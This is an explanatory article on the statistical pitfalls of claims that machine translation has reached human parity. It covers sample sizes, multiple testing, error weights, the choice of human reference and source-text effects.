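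Choosing the margin is the hard part. If only 3% of the human segments have omissions, even a margin of two percentage points would let a machine leave something out of nearly 5% and still count as equal. Kim and colleagues allowed three points on the 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and got the same result with five and seven. Three points is a quarter of the distance between the best and worst of the nine systems in their study, so the same margin would be too generous for comparing one system with another. Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can always find one that gives the answer they want.

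### How many sentences a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two error rates, p and q, at the 5% significance level, the number of sentences needed from each translation is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the 150-sentence count, context errors appeared in 4% of the sentences in H_A, the professional translation in Microsoft's data set, and in 8% of the machine-translated sentences. If those are the true rates, n is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016, or about 550. With 150 sentences, the chance of a significant result was at most three in ten.

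| Error | Rates (human, machine) | Sentences per translation in the study | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collocation, Chinese to English | 10%, 18% | 150 | 290 |
| Wrong meaning, Chinese to English | 22%, 32% | 150 | 305 |
| Omission, German to English | 0.7%, 3.3% | 150 | 430 |
| Context, Chinese to English | 4%, 8% | 150 | 550 |
| Wrong terms, German to three languages | 8.4%, 11.5% | about 630 | 1,480 |

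The figures in the last column are based on the rates the studies found, which may differ from the true rates, so they are only a guide. Still, each of these comparisons had about half the data it needed or less.

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, made a similar argument about the quality scores behind the 2018 claim. Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system, but Graham and colleagues found that these covered only 181 different sentences. Rating the same sentence repeatedly makes its score more reliable but doesn't show how well the system translates other sentences. Only 92 of the sentences came from articles first written in Chinese. On those, H_A beat one of Microsoft's best systems by an amount that a test on 110 sentences would detect about one time in three. An 80% chance of detecting it would require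 around 385 sentences.

Graham and colleagues then had crowd workers rate H_A and the system behind the parity claim again. The workers rated about 900 segments of each, in their original order within the article, and H_A scored 80.3 to the machine's 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also gave each article an overall rating. On about 110 articles, H_A scored 78.9 and the machine 76.0, a difference that was not significant. The translations were the same and the gap was nearly as large, but by the 2018 definition the machine reached parity in the second comparison and not in the first. Graham and colleagues ran the second comparison to demonstrate this problem.

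### Sixty comparisons on the same 150 sentences

Small samples hide real differences between translations, and running many tests produces false ones. Läubli and colleagues compared three pairs of translations on twenty rows of errors, which made 60 tests. At the 5% level, a test reports a difference about one time in twenty when none exists, so around three of the 60 results would have been significant even if the three translations had been equally good.

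In fact 19 did, so most of the reported differences are probably real. The five that are significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level are doubtful. They include two of the four differences in the paper's conclusion, that the machine leaves out more words and makes more mistakes in names than H_A. The simplest correction for multiple tests is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Even counting only the 20 comparisons between H_A and the machine, that gives a threshold of 0.0025. The differences in missing words (p about 0.02) and names (p about 0.04) don't pass, while those in wrong words and word order pass easily.

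This correction is harsh because many of the rows overlap, so they are not really separate tests. For example, mistakes in people's names also count in the row for all names. It would be better to pick two or three categories before annotation starts and treat any other findings as leads for the next study.

The choice of test matters too. Läubli and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of sentences as unrelated. That suited the insurance study, where each rater saw a segment in only one version. But in the 150-sentence count, all three translations came from the same Chinese sentences, some of which were presumably harder than others. McNemar's test fits this design because it uses only the sentences where one translation has the error and the other does not, and tests whether they are evenly split between the two translations.

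For instance, the annotator found words with the wrong meaning in 33 of H_A's sentences and 48 of the machine's. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.07 regardless of how many sentences had this error in both translations, but McNemar's test depends on that overlap. If 10 sentences overlapped, about as many as expected by chance, then 38 had the error only in the machine's translation and 23 only in H_A's, and McNemar's test also gives about 0.07. If 20 overlapped, those counts are 28 and 13, and the p-value falls to about 0.03, a significant difference. The published table doesn't include the overlap, but Läubli and colleagues released their data, so anyone could check.

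Hassan and colleagues wrote that a paired test could decide whether a system had reached parity, but they ran the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is not paired.

Neither Fisher's nor McNemar's test accounts for the dependence between sentences from the same article, where one misread name can recur throughout. Kim and colleagues resampled whole documents to estimate how far their system rankings could vary by chance, because resampling segments would have made the rankings look more certain than they were.

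### How weights can reverse a verdict

Most studies combine error counts into a single score that weights major errors more heavily than minor ones. The size of that weight can decide whether the human or the machine scores better. Suppose that in 100 segments a translator makes 60 minor errors and 10 major ones, while a machine makes 35 minor and 16 major. The machine scores better if a major error counts as much as three minor ones, but the translator scores better if it counts as much as five.

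| Points for a major error | Translator | Machine | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 83 | Machine |
| 5 | 110 | 115 | Translator |
| 10 | 160 | 195 | Translator |

The verdict changes at a weight of (60 − 35) ÷ (16 − 10), or about 4.2 points, where the two scores are equal. All the weights in the table come from real schemes. The company that compared GPT-4 with its translators described a weight of 3, Freitag and colleagues chose 5, and a later version of MQM recommends 10.

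A similar reversal occurs in real data from WMT's 2026 evaluation. Human translations made from scratch had 0.92 minor and 0.30 major errors per segment, while post-edited machine translations had 0.45 and 0.36. If a major error counts 5 times as much as a minor one, the post-edited translations score better, with 2.25 penalty points per segment to 2.42. If it counts 10 times as much, they score worse, with 4.05 to 3.92. The two sets cover partly different texts, so these scores don't firmly establish which method is better.

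Freitag and colleagues counted a major error as five minor ones because that weight gave stable rankings. Stable rankings matter in a competition between systems, but they do not show that one major error harms a reader as much as five minor ones.

Critical errors make the score even more sensitive. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, evaluated French machine translations of English research abstracts with weights of 1 for minor errors, 5 for major and 25 for critical. Their full scorecard for one 147-word abstract lists 16 minor errors and 5 major ones. These add up to 41 points, or 27.9 per 100 words, for a score of 72.1 out of 100. If the annotator had graded one of the major errors as critical, the score would have been 58.5. Reporting the minor, major and critical counts separately avoids this problem, as does checking whether the verdict holds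 for every reasonable weight.

### Which human translator

Parity with "human translation" means parity with one translator's work on one occasion. Läubli and colleagues list several reasons why professional work can fall short. A translator who is not a native speaker of the source language may misunderstand it, and one who is not a native speaker of the target language may write it clumsily. A translator used to product manuals may struggle with news. Translators also work better when they have time to check their work and a reason to care, such as a reputation to protect. Low pay presumably reduces both, since a badly paid translator has to get through more text in a day. Skill also makes a large difference, since senior translators in the GPT-4 study made about half as many major errors as junior ones.

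Editing the human translation also changes the comparison. Läubli and colleagues had professional translators compare H_A directly with H_B, a second translation that a native English speaker had polished. For whole articles, the translators found H_A more accurate 64% of the time and H_B 27%. They preferred H_B for fluency, by 44% to 34%, but the difference was not significant. H_A was rated significantly more accurate than the machine translation and H_B was not, so whether the system reached parity depended on which agency supplied the human translation. The margins over the machine were fairly close, though, at 15 and 9 percentage points, so part of this reversal comes from the significance threshold.

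Läubli and colleagues recommend comparing machines with human translations that have not been heavily edited for fluency, because this tests accuracy more cleanly. But they note that agencies typically do revise for fluency, so a customer choosing between a machine and an agency is often comparing the machine with something like H_B.

Post-edited text retains some of the machine's output, so comparing a machine translation with it partly compares the machine with itself. Minder and colleagues had two groups correct 24 machine-translated abstracts about language technology. One group consisted of researchers in that field, and the other was a mix of translators, linguists, teachers and students.

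| Errors remaining after post-editing | Field experts | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors left as they were | 68 | 131 |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| New errors in text that had been correct | 33 | 26 |
| Total | 131 | 190 |

More than two-thirds of the errors left after translators and linguists edited the machine output were machine errors they had not corrected. Counting these as human errors would make human and machine mistakes look misleadingly similar. Subject knowledge seems to have helped editors more than translation skill, but there were only four translators and linguists, and the subject experts could edit abstracts of their own papers.

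The rating experiment by Graham and colleagues shows the effect on a parity test. It included a third version, an online system's output that people had corrected. This version scored 76.6, nearly the same as Microsoft's 76.5, and the sample of about 900 segments was large enough to make the tie meaningful. Graham and colleagues accept the tie as a sign that Microsoft's system was very good, but not as evidence of parity with human translation.

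### Which source text

Graham and colleagues separated Microsoft's ratings for sentences originally written in Chinese from its ratings for those originally written in English, which made up half of the test set.

| Original language | Sentences | Microsoft's system | H_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| English | 89 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Both together | 181 | 69.0 | 68.5 |

The machine's half-point lead averages a lower score than H_A on text originally written in Chinese and a higher score on text translated from English. Toral and colleagues found that H_A's advantage on the originally Chinese text was significant, both in their own evaluation and in Microsoft's ratings, though 92 sentences is a small sample for the latter. When Läubli and colleagues had five people rank the translations, H_A was also significantly better on the originally Chinese texts, and the machine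 was ahead on the others, but not significantly.

Translated text is usually simpler, partly because a translator may use one word where the author used several synonyms. To measure this, Läubli and colleagues divided the number of different words by the total number of words in samples of equal length. The ratio was 13% higher for the original Chinese than for the Chinese translated from English.

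Machines score higher in nearly every language pair when the source text is itself a translation. In WMT's 2017 and 2018 evaluations, the average advantage ranged from 1.7 points out of 100 for Russian to English to 18 points for English to Latvian. In most pairs, the ranking of the systems barely changed because they all gained. The effect does distort comparisons with people, because the human translation H_A gained only 3 points on the translated half while Microsoft's system gained more than 9. WMT switched to original source texts in 2019.

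These ratings measure overall quality, so they don't show which categories of error become rarer. Errors with ambiguous words are a likely candidate, because translators tend to write more explicitly than the original author, and choosing the wrong sense of a word is a typical machine error.

### What error counts leave out

A translation can have no marked errors and still lose information or sound foreign. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but drops the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd. Most annotators would probably mark no errors in the first version.

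Flamich and colleagues argue that this is a general conflict and that no single score can capture it. They define accuracy as the average closeness of a system's translations to the source or to a reference translation. A system is perfectly natural if nobody can reliably tell its translations, taken together, from texts that people originally wrote in the target language. These are separate properties, since a system that ignored the source and printed random newspaper sentences in that language would be perfectly natural but not accurate.

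They then consider the best accuracy that any system could reach at or above a required level of naturalness. Raising that level can only rule systems out, so the best possible accuracy never goes up. Under a mild mathematical condition, it falls faster as the level rises, so the last bit of naturalness reduces accuracy the most.

The proof allows the best accuracy to stay level, in which case there would be no tradeoff. To rule this out, Flamich and colleagues add a less rigorous argument. The output of a perfectly accurate system depends on the source texts, but the way people write English does not depend on which German texts are being translated, so the two would match only by coincidence. This seems right for most language pairs, but it does not show how large the tradeoff is. They expect it to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and larger between German and Japanese.

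To test the tradeoff, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English segment in a WMT test set. They then picked the best candidate for different balances of accuracy and naturalness, measuring naturalness by how predictable the text was to a language model. As the theory predicts, the more natural selections were less accurate. The systems entered in the competition all fell short of the curve these selections formed, and those that human judges liked best came closest to it. Predictability is a crude measure of naturalness, however, because bland text is predictable too.

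Human error marks from the same competition also fit the theory. Among weaker systems, those with fewer accuracy errors also had fewer fluency errors. Among the best systems, those with fewer accuracy errors tended to have more fluency errors, most clearly from English into German and from Japanese into Chinese. One system that led on automatic measures was strong on accuracy but weaker on fluency, and human judges preferred others. The evidence for this reversal comes from a handful of top systems in each language pair.

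If the best machines and the best translators are both near the limit, a tie on the total score may hide a real difference. In the GPT-4 study, the model and the mid-level translators had nearly the same combined score for accuracy and fluency errors, 24.1 and 23.3, but the model had fewer accuracy errors and more fluency errors. Flamich and colleagues want evaluators to report the two separately, which error counts by category already make possible. But counting fluency errors is not the same as measuring naturalness in their sense. An annotator who goes through a text segment by segment will catch bad grammar but can't mark that a system uses the same safe word in every article.

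### How defenders of parity claims can reply

Hassan and colleagues anticipated many of these objections by limiting their claim to one test set and one set of human translations. On that reading, the claim still stands if the system does worse than H_A on original Chinese text, because that text was only half of the test set.

The reply is correct but limited, and it applies to the critics too. Graham and colleagues say their results show only that this one system did not match human translators on the WMT 2017 news test, and nothing about machine translation in general. The book chapter *Recent claims of human-machine parity in translation highlight core issues* describes how researchers also refuted parity claims from WMT's 2018 and 2019 evaluations, and how these disputes led to recommendations for human evaluation.

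A narrow definition of parity does not help with small samples, though. Hassan and colleagues' intuitive definition requires a bilingual person to judge the two translations equivalent, and finding no difference among 181 sentences is weak evidence of equivalence. They also write in their abstract that the system's quality is "at human parity when compared to professional human translations", which few readers would take to mean only one set of translations of one test.

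Defenders of parity claims have a better argument, which is that professionals also differ from one another. If two agencies' translations of the same articles differ as much as H_A and H_B do, it seems unfair to require a machine to match the better one, and it might be enough for its errors to fall within the range of competent professionals. Testing this takes at least two independent human translations of every text, which the larger studies have. In the 2020 data from Freitag and colleagues, every human translation had fewer error points than every machine translation, so the machines were outside the human range. A year later, two machines had fewer error points than one of the four human translations of the German news, so they were within the range.
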